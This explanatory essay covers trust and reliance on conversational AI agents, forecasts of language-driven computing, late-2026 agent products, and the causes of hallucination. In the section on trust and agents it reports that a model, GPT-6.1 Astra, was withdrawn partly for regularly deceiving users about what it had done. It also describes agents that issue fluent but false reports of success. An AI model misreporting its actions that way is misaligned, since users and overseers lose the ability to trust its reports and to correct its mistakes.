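# Trust in conversational AI agents as the main way of using computers, and what hallucination does to it

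## What trust in a conversational agent means and how it is measured

A conversational agent is an AI system that answers questions or carries out tasks when a person instructs it in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Someone who needs a dentist's appointment can type "find me a slot next week, after work, and put it in my calendar", and an agent with access to the clinic's booking page and the calendar can do both. With the older graphical interface, the person uses windows, menus and buttons to open the clinic's site, pick a date and enter the appointment in the calendar. They see each step happen, whereas someone who uses an agent mostly sees one sentence at the end, such as "Done, Tuesday at six", and has to decide whether to believe it.

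That would be easy if agents were always right, or if their mistakes were easy to recognize. But the language models behind them sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with such errors, cites the chatbot on Air Canada's website, which gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A wrong answer like this can be as fluent (smooth, natural and well formed) as a right one.

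Definitions of hallucination differ. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) limits the term to confident errors, so a wrong date that comes with "I'm not sure, but" is a guess rather than a hallucination. Under this definition, a model that learned to hedge its errors would hallucinate less even if its answers were no more accurate. Abstention, in which a model outputs "I don't know" instead of an answer, lowers the count under any definition, but it usually also removes some answers that would have been right.

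### Trust and reliance

Engineers and psychologists were studying trust in machines long before chatbots, mostly in cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004), which many chatbot studies still start from. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as a behavior. Drawing on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argued that beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

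Chatbot researchers usually merge Lee and See's belief and attitude into a simpler definition of trust, which is a person's belief that the agent will be right or will do what the person asked. Reliance is acting on the agent's output, whether or not the person trusts the agent.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With conversational agents, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

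People also rely on agents they do not much trust. One student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI hallucinates but said, "I use it way more than I probably should," because they valued being able to ask it questions in private, without judgment. Students in the same study avoided human experts for fear of looking incompetent. These self-reports do not establish how common the pattern is, but they do show a motive for reliance unrelated to accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other such motives, including saving time and reducing workload.

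### Skepticism and verification

Blanchard and colleagues argue that studies often conflate reliance on an answer with two things a person may do between receiving it and acting on it. The first is skepticism, which means recognizing that the answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. The second is verification, which means checking the answer against another source. Verification includes both attempting a check and catching the error, because a person can attempt a check and still miss the error.

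Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly states that customers may return opened headphones. One customer has doubts but is in a hurry and buys anyway (skepticism and reliance, no verification). Another looks up the returns policy, reads the one for a different country by mistake, and buys the headphones reassured (failed verification). A third never believes chatbots, so he rejects the answer without having found anything wrong with it and shops elsewhere. A fourth has no doubts but checks every policy out of habit and catches the error. A researcher who recorded only purchases would put the first two customers in the same group as someone who believed the chatbot completely.

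People may check an answer for reasons other than distrust, as the fourth customer does. Researchers often assume that people check less as they trust more, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that the work it reviews had not directly tested this in everyday, open-ended chatbot use.

Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to skepticism. Something in the answer may prompt it, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the person already knows. Or the person may know that a certain kind of content, such as citations or medical guidance, is error-prone or risky, and be wary of it however good the answer looks. Designers try to encourage this wariness with cues, which are anything shown with an answer that is meant to help the user judge it, for example a source, a warning or a confidence statement.

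The review's main conclusion is that most experimenters show people a cue, record whether reliance changes and infer the steps in between without measuring them. Its summary table marks all 18 studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification and only two as examining skepticism. The reviewers find the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings that AI can make mistakes. Cues that point to where a system tends to fail look more promising, though the evidence is limited. No study varied the category of content, so it is still unknown whether people are warier of, say, medical answers than of restaurant tips. Most of the evidence comes from neighboring settings such as AI-assisted search and quizzes, because field studies of companies' own chatbots are rare.

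### Why the right average is not enough

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often the agent is right. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A person's overall level of trust can be calibrated even if they don't know which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to believe right answers more than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

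The same thing can happen to people. For example, suppose an agent gives 100 answers and 90 are right. User A is 90% confident in each answer and accepts them all. User B rejects 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. User C also rejects 13 answers but picks them at random. The figures for C are averages.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 90 | 85 | 78.3 |
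| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 10 | 2 | 8.7 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 20% | 87% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | about 6% | 13% |

A's average level of trust is exactly right, but A still accepts every wrong answer. The right average is therefore not enough to protect a user from errors. B and C each accept 87 answers, so counting acceptances would not distinguish them, but C accepts more than four times as many wrong answers as B. B is better protected because of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

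B catches 8 errors but also rejects 5 right answers. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, B does better, with 7 mistakes to A's 10. B loses that advantage once rejecting a right answer is 1.6 times as bad as accepting a wrong one (8 ÷ 5), or at a lower ratio if B had to spend time checking.

Accepting everything, as A does, may be the best policy for someone who cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones and has no better source than an agent that is right nine times in ten. Under the usual definition of overreliance, A still fails ten times, because the definition considers only how each answer turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to it partly because it treats a close call and a reckless one alike. They propose to measure separately how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree and how well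 the person chooses when to follow it, and to express each shortfall as lost payoff. If A, B and C would each have answered all 100 questions differently from the agent on their own, the whole difference between B and C is the second kind of shortfall, which they call discrimination loss. The remedies also differ. Someone who misjudges an agent's overall accuracy may only need to be told the figure, whereas someone who cannot tell when to follow it may need better information about each answer, or a reason to examine it more carefully.

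How much people say they trust an agent can depend on the stakes. A respondent to a survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80% when the information had to be correct. The stakes don't change how accurate an answer is, so the respondent probably wants more certainty before acting when errors matter. People use "trust" to mean both how likely they think an answer is to be right and how certain they need to be before acting on it, which is one reason that asking them how much they trust an agent gives imprecise results.

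### What the measures capture

Of the measures of trust, surveys are the least tied to any particular answer. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, compared with 38% for personal relationships. These percentages are shares of people rather than degrees of belief, so comparing them with an accuracy rate can't show whether the British public's trust is calibrated.

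Questionnaires after a task come closer. Participants in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I can trust the system" and others about deception, harm, integrity and dependability. These ratings reflect an impression of the whole system, and partly of its motives. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be converted into an expected share of right answers either.

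Researchers need a judgment on each answer to measure calibration and discrimination. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants for the probability that each of a model's answers was correct. To measure calibration, they grouped the judgments by stated confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0. To measure discrimination, they computed how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. User A would score 0 on calibration and 0.5 on discrimination, counting ties as half. User B would score about 0.87 on discrimination, treating acceptance and rejection as two levels of confidence. The participants, who judged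 models that are now old, scored about 0.6 on discrimination, much closer to A than to B.

Behavioral measures record what people do with an answer. The simplest is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It overstates reliance, because some people would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers therefore often ask for the person's own answer first, then count how often people switch or, for numerical estimates, measure how far they move. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this two-step design in 20 of them. They stress that neither agreement nor switching shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately, by following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. To measure that, researchers have to sort the cases by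 whether the advice was right. Some also sort them by whether the person's first answer was right, which separates people who corrected themselves with the AI's help from people who kept a correct answer despite bad advice.

The design fits a quiz better than a conversation. People seldom write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, and a user who keeps an agent's outline, drops one of its figures and rewords the rest has neither accepted nor rejected its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking edits, clicks on sources and influence from turn to turn. Conversation logs help with some of this, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users write next and show little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

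Ratings and behavior often agree, but not reliably enough for one to replace the other. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it on 61% of final trials. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that set claims beside their evidence lowered people's stated trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. With 26 participants, this is weak evidence of no effect, but it is a good reason not to report a fall in trust as a fall in reliance.

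Satisfaction is an even worse stand-in for appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues cite a search experiment in which people enjoyed the AI tool more but made less accurate decisions with it, and they conclude that neither satisfaction nor confidence is a sufficient proxy. The example of the 100 answers shows why. User A never checks, never rejects a good answer and gets a quick, fluent reply every time. Unless A receives feedback, meaning A learns afterwards whether an output was right, the ten errors don't affect A's experience of the agent. User B has spent the session doubting and discarding answers, and might well give the agent a lower rating than A does.

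## The arguments that language will become the main way of using computers

Forecasts that people will soon run their computers by talking to them usually combine three claims. The first is that people will mostly type or say what they want instead of clicking on it. The second is that an agent will operate the software for them, choosing the steps and carrying them out. The third is that ready-made application screens, which a designer creates once for all users, will disappear.

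In *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, predicts that people will reach AI through messaging, that AI will use computers in people's place, and that pre-built interfaces will die out. "These are not three separate predictions," he writes, echoing Steve Jobs, who introduced the iPhone as three products and then revealed that they were one device.

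These three claims don't always hold together, though. A doctor who dictates notes into a form gives input in language but delegates nothing. A thermostat that learns when its owner comes home takes over a decision without any conversation. A house-hunter can hand a search to a chatbot and still get the results on a map that a property site designed years ago. Evidence for one claim may therefore have little bearing on the other two.

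### The case for

In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates forecast that within five years people would no longer need a different application for each task and would instead tell their device what they wanted in everyday language (Taylor, 2023, *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*). Under this forecast, language would handle input and delegation and replace at least some screens.

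Gates's five-year forecast, which runs to November 2028, depends on agents having more information about a person than any single application has. In 2023 a chatbot could find hotels within a budget. Gates expected an agent to also take into account when its user travels and whether they like returning to the same place, and then to book the kind of restaurant they enjoy. People would have to let one agent see their calendar, messages and spending, because without that access it would have little more information about them than a hotel site has. The forecast also depends on price, and Gates thought competition would make agents "very inexpensive". VentureBeat's *As Bill Gates invests in personal AI* pointed out that he already had a stake in the field, which his post did not mention.

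In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen (2023) gives a historical reason to expect people to delegate tasks to computers. He divides computing into periods by what the user has to specify. In batch processing, from about 1945, users submitted a whole job at once, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected a printout the next morning. One mistake in the deck could ruin the run. From about 1964, users gave one command at a time and could look at each result before deciding what to do next. Nielsen includes graphical interfaces in this period because clicking "Print" is also a command. With generative AI, users state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the machine. His example is a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons. He estimates that the picture would have taken hundreds of commands in the 2021 version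 of Photoshop, while an image generator made four versions from one sentence in a few seconds.

This argument assumes that people often know what they want without knowing, or caring, how to produce it. When that is true, an interface that asks only for the outcome saves them most of the work. But people also find out what they want by trying things, and Nielsen credited command-based systems with allowing this, because users can change course as results come in. He disliked the space suits in a picture he had generated, and complained that the tools of the time gave poor support for refining a result. He called himself "a GUI bigot" (graphical user interface) and expected a hybrid in which clicking remains but has a lesser role.

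Thompson's argument starts from what people want software for. In 2013 Facebook offered a phone home screen built around friends, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said people rather than apps were the center of the world. In reply, Thompson counted 151 apps on his own phone, which did 80 different jobs, only four of them about people. He cared about the jobs, and Facebook's design made them harder to do. In 2026 the same reasoning favors agents. If an app is only a means to a job, people should be happy to drop it once an agent can do the job without it. Thompson's phone now holds 689 apps, most of which he rarely opens.

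That works well for tax forms and parking permits, but less well when people want to spend time in the app itself, as with a game or a feed of friends' photographs. Thompson's own habits fit this pattern. He has mainly kept using apps for messaging and social media, and has recently added ChatGPT and Claude.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for voice in a July 2026 interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, which appears in Chinese in 智东西's *OpenAI总裁放出狠话* (2026). He argued that people have spent decades adapting to machines, and have injured their wrists doing so, although talking comes more naturally to them. He also said that typing is about a quarter as fast as speaking, and that he expected the great majority of interaction to move to voice. He himself still prefers to type quick messages, and speaks when he has something longer to explain.

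Brockman describes an ordinary morning built on delegation. An agent has worked overnight and presents a budget, a project and a plan, and its user approves or rejects each one over coffee. In Brockman's account, everyone becomes a manager. The user in this scene hardly needs language, since two buttons would be enough to approve or reject each item.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT at OpenAI, predicted in an October 2026 podcast interview that agents will perform most actions on the internet (summarized in nextbigwhat's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken*, 2026). He also expects people to stop configuring agents by hand, because the agents will run continuously and learn their users' goals from feedback.

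Sottiaux's forecast that agents will take a majority of actions could come true soon without language becoming the main way most people use computers. An agent can take many more actions than a person doing the same task. Suppose 100 people each book a hotel, and ten of them use an agent. If the other 90 look at 20 pages each and each agent looks at 200 to compare prices, agents account for 2,000 of the 3,800 page views, or 53%, even though 90% of people still book by hand. Sottiaux and Brockman also sell agents, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their expectations.

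### Speed

The best-known recent essay on the other side is Julian Lehr's *The case against conversational interfaces* (2025). Lehr treats language as a way of transferring data, and judges it by its speed and how much information it loses. He thinks language preserves information well. A nod or a thumbs-up carries less information than a sentence, but people use gestures wherever they can because they are quicker.

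Lehr objects that language is slow. He gives average rates of about 150 words per minute for speaking, 60 for typing on a desktop keyboard and 36 for typing on a phone. He says thoughts form at 1,000 to 3,000 words per minute, so putting them into words slows people down. The figure for thought is the weakest, because much of what people think doesn't come in countable words. Lehr calls his speeds very simplified averages and asks readers to look at the pattern.

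By Lehr's averages, speech is 2.5 times as fast as typing on a desktop keyboard and about four times as fast as typing on a phone. Its advantage is therefore smaller at a desk, where Lehr thinks people do most of their serious work.

Lehr thinks, however, that pressing a button is usually faster than speaking. He estimates that asking Google aloud for today's weather in San Francisco takes ten times as long as tapping the weather app. Keyboard shortcuts are even faster. Practiced users can make a word bold with one key combination, without thinking about it. Better models don't reduce the delay, because it comes from saying the request.

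Checking the weather favors Lehr's argument because it takes only one tap. For a rough comparison on longer tasks, suppose an instruction has 20 words and each click, including finding the right button, takes two seconds. At Lehr's rates, the instruction takes 8 seconds to say, 20 seconds to type on a desktop and 33 seconds to type on a phone, so it saves time if it replaces more than 4, 10 or about 17 clicks respectively. Most jobs that Gates and Nielsen describe would take many more clicks than that, and most of Lehr's examples would take far fewer, so the three disagree less than their titles suggest.

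The calculation leaves out the time a person spends checking what the agent did. If checking takes 30 seconds, a spoken instruction saves time only if it replaces more than 19 clicks, rather than more than 4. For tasks between those two sizes, language is faster only if the person trusts the agent enough to skip the check.

Lehr opposes only part of what the technologists predict. He doesn't expect chat to replace Excel or the design program Figma, but he wants an AI command layer that works across all of a person's tools and can be called by voice while their hands are busy. He once saw a team add a voice assistant to the strategy game StarCraft II, where speech gave players an extra channel beside mouse and keyboard. His ideal of communication comes from his grandfather, who after fifty years of marriage passed the butter before his wife asked for it. A computer that did the same would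 be a very good agent that needed no language. Nielsen gave a similar example in 2023, of a car that unlocks as its owner pulls the door handle. If agents become good enough at anticipating what people want, people could delegate more to them while using less language.

### Putting a request into words

Speed matters only to people who can say what they want. In 2023 Nielsen thought it likely that half the population of rich countries was not articulate enough to get good results from the chatbots of the day. In *Intent by Discovery*, he calls this the articulation barrier. He notes that literacy researchers classify about half the adults in countries such as the United States and Germany as low-literacy, and that writing a description is harder than reading one. He sees the advice industry around "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests to AI, as a symptom of the problem, because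 people shouldn't need lessons in how to ask.

Some goals are also hard for anyone to describe. Most people would struggle to specify the curve of a chair leg in words, but they could pick the one they like from a row of pictures. Nielsen therefore recommends galleries of styles. He also wants agents to save preferences on a page that users can read and correct, so that people don't have to restate the same constraints in every session.

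The estimate of one half is an inference from literacy levels, not a count of people who tried a chatbot and failed. By Brockman's account, nearly a billion people a week were using ChatGPT by July 2026, so the barrier doesn't keep most people out. Less articulate users could still get worse results, which usage figures don't measure. Speech removes the need to spell and type, but the speaker still has to decide what to ask for and which details matter.

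### What the software allows

Another objection is that a language interface doesn't add to what a program can do. Explosion, a company that makes language-processing software, gives the example of an application with four functions: checking the weather, checking the calendar, calling one's mother and telling a joke. With a graphical interface, the user clicks on a point on the screen, and the program finds which of four buttons contains it. With a language interface, the program turns the user's words into numbers, which also mark a point, and finds the nearest function. Asking "What's the weather?" therefore does the same thing as clicking the weather button, and the program still has only four functions however well it interprets the question.

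Another drawback of the language version is that an empty text box, unlike a screen with four buttons, doesn't show the user what is possible. Explosion compares it to nested menus whose contents nobody has listed. The company's own preferences suggest that seeing the fields is more useful when the request has to be more exact. It would happily use language to find a nearby café with WiFi and vegetarian food that is open after ten, but would rather fill in a web form on a laptop to book a flight to Australia.

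The essay describes assistants like the older Siri, which matched each request to a function that a programmer had written in advance. The one exception it allows, but advises against, is a system that turns the user's instructions into new code and runs it. It also says that having an assistant operate a phone through the screen, as a person does, is insane. Agents now do both. OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes and runs programs, and Brockman described a desktop version of ChatGPT that can control the computer and its browser.

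An agent that can write code weakens this objection considerably, because it can combine functions in ways that no designer planned. It can sort a folder of receipts by city even if no program has a button for that. But it can't use a function that doesn't exist or that it has no permission to use. If an airline's system has no way to hold a seat for a day, the agent can't hold one, however the user words the request. An honest agent would report this, but one that hallucinates might report that the seat is being held. The user, who never saw the airline's page, wouldn't know that it has no option to hold a seat.

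### The debate of 1997

Computer scientists were arguing about delegating tasks to software long before language models could do many of those tasks. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the idea publicly, and the magazine *interactions* printed the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that keep the things a person works on visible and let the person act on them in quick, small, reversible steps. Dragging a file to the trash is an example. In a house-finding program from his laboratory, users moved a price slider and houses outside their range disappeared from a map.

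Shneiderman argued that people want to control their computers, predict what will happen, and feel responsible for the result. An agent that acts on its own judgment threatens all three, and it is unclear who should be held responsible when it makes a mistake. He thought good displays could give people much of the power that agents were meant to provide.

Maes replied that direct manipulation suited earlier computers, whose contents changed only when their owners changed them. By 1997 people were connected to networks where information changed constantly, and many had no training. Nobody could look at everything, so people would have to delegate some of the work to agents. She accepted that users needed to understand what an agent was doing and be able to take back control, and she presented agents as a complement to direct manipulation, not a substitute.

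Maes's agents didn't depend on conversation. They typically learned by watching what a person did, and then offered to do it for them. The debate is therefore about delegation and hardly about language. Maes's premise has grown stronger, since people have far more messages, files and services to deal with than they had in 1997. Shneiderman's concerns remain open. The biggest change is that language models let people give agents much broader tasks, which makes it harder to predict what the agents will do.

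### Screens on demand and mixed interfaces

In response to the complaint that language is a poor way to show things, advocates of agents say that the agent can make a screen when the user needs one. In his interview with Stern, Brockman asked ChatGPT aloud to check his upcoming travel for conflicts. It answered by voice, then built a small web page with the itinerary and opened it in his browser. *The Interface Is No Longer the Product*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, suggests how this could spread. Applications would keep their contents in a structured form that agents can read, change and check directly, and a slide deck or dashboard would become one output among others.

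Generated screens answer an objection to language output, since a person can read a table of flights much faster than a voice can read it out. But they don't address Lehr's point about input, which is that a practiced user is fast because the same key always does the same thing. Users can't build up that practice on a screen that differs each time. A generated screen can also show a hallucinated departure time that looks just like the correct ones. If generated screens became the norm, ready-made screens would disappear, as Thompson predicts, but people would still be looking at screens and clicking on them.

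A mixed interface keeps the ready-made screen and adds conversation around it. In 2025, OpenAI began letting people use other companies' applications inside ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Dev Day*, McGuinness describes a demonstration in which a user asked for houses for sale in Pittsburgh. The property site Zillow supplied a map and a list, and the user could then ask ChatGPT about the selected houses. The user stated the goal in words and judged the results on a map much as Shneiderman's users had.

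Nielsen expects most mature systems to settle into some such mixture, with three layers. In the top layer, people state what they want by voice, text or camera. In the middle layer, the agent sets out its plan, says where its information comes from and asks for consent before any high-stakes action. The bottom layer is the familiar graphical interface, for fine corrections and emergencies. Nielsen writes that the screen "will not disappear; it will be demoted", and that people will use it to inspect and correct work that begins elsewhere. If he is right, the claim about delegation and most of the claim about input are correct, but the claim about screens is wrong.

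### Products and use in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched agents called dots, which come close to what the technologists describe. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, reports that a user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot has its own computer in the cloud, works in the background across the applications it can reach, and contacts the user when it needs a decision. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that people assign it work by text message or through the workplace programs Slack and Teams. It asks before sensitive steps such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software.

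*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes the technology journalist Casey Newton's short trial of a dot. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. To help fill out a form for an insurance broker, it found the lease, searched city websites and looked through budget documents. Newton was impressed. The insurance form is a good example of a task worth delegating, because a person would have had to go through several programs to fill in a few boxes.

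Dots therefore support the claims about input and delegation, at least by showing that both are now possible. They are much weaker evidence of what most people will do. OpenAI at first limited them to subscribers on its more expensive plans, one dot each, and didn't offer them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Meta aimed its rival agent, Muse, at the general public, and it topped the download charts soon after launch. Downloads show that many people were curious about handing over a task, but not how many kept doing it.

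OpenAI's launch is evidence against the claim that ready-made screens will soon vanish. The same event introduced ChatGPT Space, an area where people and agents work together on documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Several people and agents can edit one deck at the same time and leave comments. OpenAI would have little reason to build new screens if it expected them to vanish soon.

Microsoft has been moving Windows in the same direction, more cautiously. In 2025 it wanted its assistant, Copilot, to become the main way people interact with Windows 11, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft wants Copilot to become the main way people interact*. The agent features it was testing then could handle simple jobs such as sorting photos, but couldn't yet control complex software reliably. Microsoft planned to add support for agents to the taskbar in April 2026, with the feature off by default.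 Users who turned it on could hover over an icon to follow an agent's progress, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11*.

On October 7, 2026, Microsoft announced a larger change, in which Copilot will become part of Windows itself and be able, for example, to collect the files a person needs for their taxes from all over a laptop (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). Microsoft's own announcement, which a user forum copied as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, adds that Copilot will act only with the user's permission and that people will be able to start actions from the taskbar search box. Microsoft promised the Copilot features for "the coming months" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*).

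These plans suggest that the most widely used desktop system is moving toward delegation. They also support language input, to the extent that people type requests into the search box. The taskbar, windows and files stay where they are. Herrera also notes that many users had complained about Copilot's constant presence in Windows. Those complaints show that an assistant's presence on every screen is a poor measure of whether people want it there, though they don't show that users reject agents.

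The best evidence on what people use chatbots for is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study done with OpenAI. The researchers used software to classify a large sample of messages from consumer accounts, without anyone reading them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming made up about 4% of messages. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in 11%, as when they expressed a feeling.

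By mid-2025, a great many people were giving a computer input in ordinary language every week, but mostly not to operate software. "Producing something" usually meant producing text, which the person then had to move into an email or a document. Seeking information did replace some searching and clicking, but much of the rest, such as talking through a problem, had no graphical equivalent. Lehr says the hour he spent walking and talking to ChatGPT about his essay was likewise a new use, and didn't replace any of his use of existing programs. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit or otherwise work on text the user supplied, as one would expect if people find it easier to start from a draft than to describe what they want from scratch.

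The study predates dots by more than a year, and agents have improved a great deal since. The closest thing to a newer figure comes from Brockman, in the interview that 智东西 translated. He said Codex, which acts on a computer as well as answering, had 10 million weekly users, about 1% of ChatGPT's nearly one billion. The true share of people who delegate tasks is probably higher, since ChatGPT itself had gained the ability to act and other companies offer agents too. But Codex's users had doubled from 5 million in the two weeks after OpenAI merged it into the ChatGPT desktop application, so some of them may have opened it only because it appeared there. Of the three claims, the one about language input has by far the most actual use to support it. Delegation has capable products and fast growth from a small base, while the predicted end of ready-made screens has only demonstrations to support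 it.

### Why trust matters more when an agent does the work

Someone who moves a meeting in a calendar program could notice a mistake at each step, such as the wrong week or a missing colleague, without deliberately checking. An agent's one-sentence report, "I've moved the meeting to Friday and told everyone," would read the same even if the agent had picked the wrong Friday, left out a colleague or sent no updates.

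The user of a well-designed graphical interface chooses each step and sees the state of things after it, so they at least know what they asked for and roughly how far it got, even though programs can fail silently and few people know what happens after they press a button. Nielsen pointed out in 2023 that a result is harder to fix when the user doesn't know how it was produced. Stating an outcome is in some ways a return to punched cards, because people hand over a whole job and find out at the end how it went. Nielsen's later essay makes this comparison for agents that run for 30 hours or more. But a faulty batch job tended to produce no output or obvious nonsense, whereas an agent that makes a mistake can still produce a fluent report of success.

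People could watch the agent work. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) told users of its experimental agent to "monitor their work closely" and said they could review the actions it had taken. This is reasonable for a short task, but a person who watches every step loses most of the time that delegating was supposed to save. By October 2026 Microsoft was describing agents that run around the clock, often with nobody watching each step.

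Nielsen instead proposes a receipt after each task that summarizes what the agent changed, which systems it touched, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. Whether this helps depends on what produces the receipt. If the language model writes it, the receipt may also be false, whereas a log that the calendar program writes when it sends an update is evidence that the update went out. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned.

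Nielsen also proposes that people extend an agent's authority gradually. The agent would start by drafting, take low-risk actions once it had proved reliable, and make payments or send messages last. Managers do the same with new employees, and it is probably the most sensible way to start. But someone has to check how the early tasks went. If an agent leaves a colleague off an invitation and nobody notices, its user counts the task as a success and is more willing to let it handle the next meeting alone.

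## Why models give fluent false answers and how often they do

### Writing a sentence without the fact

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the pieces that come next in that text. They call this stage pretraining and its product a base model.

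Suppose a model's training text has millions of sentences like "Maria Keller was born on 12 May." All of them help the model learn that a day and a month follow "born on", but only the sentences about Maria Keller help it learn her birthday, and for most people there is one such sentence or none. If a user asks for the birthday of someone the text never mentioned, the model can still complete the sentence. It gives each of the 365 dates a similar, tiny probability and picks one. The user sees "14 March", with no sign that the other 364 dates were about as likely. The model could output "I don't know", but the training text has few examples of that answer because people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

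A model learns how to form a sentence from millions of examples, but the fact it states may have appeared in only one of them, or in none. Nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so fluency doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three chatbots each gave a different wrong title that was plausible for his field.

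Someone who asks a model a question only once doesn't see when its answers disagree, so several methods of detecting hallucinations repeat the question and compare the answers, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). The same paper points out that wrong answers are not always random guesses. Models also repeat common human misconceptions, and can give the same one every time.

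### From predicting text to making errors

Kalai and colleagues asked how many errors a base model should make even if its training text contained none. To answer this, they compared writing statements with judging whether statements are true. A model that never wrote a falsehood would give every false statement a probability of zero, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell true statements from false ones. A model whose probabilities are a poor guide to what is true must therefore write some falsehoods.

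To make this exact, they take a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text and half are random plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the gap were large, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

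The proof has two cases. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement very little probability. Because the model is calibrated, the missing probability can't have gone to the accepted statements, and the other rejected valid statements can hold little of it, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

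For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. This is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so its judging error rate is 50%. By the formula, at least 99.7% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong, which matches the 364 out of 365 expected from guessing.

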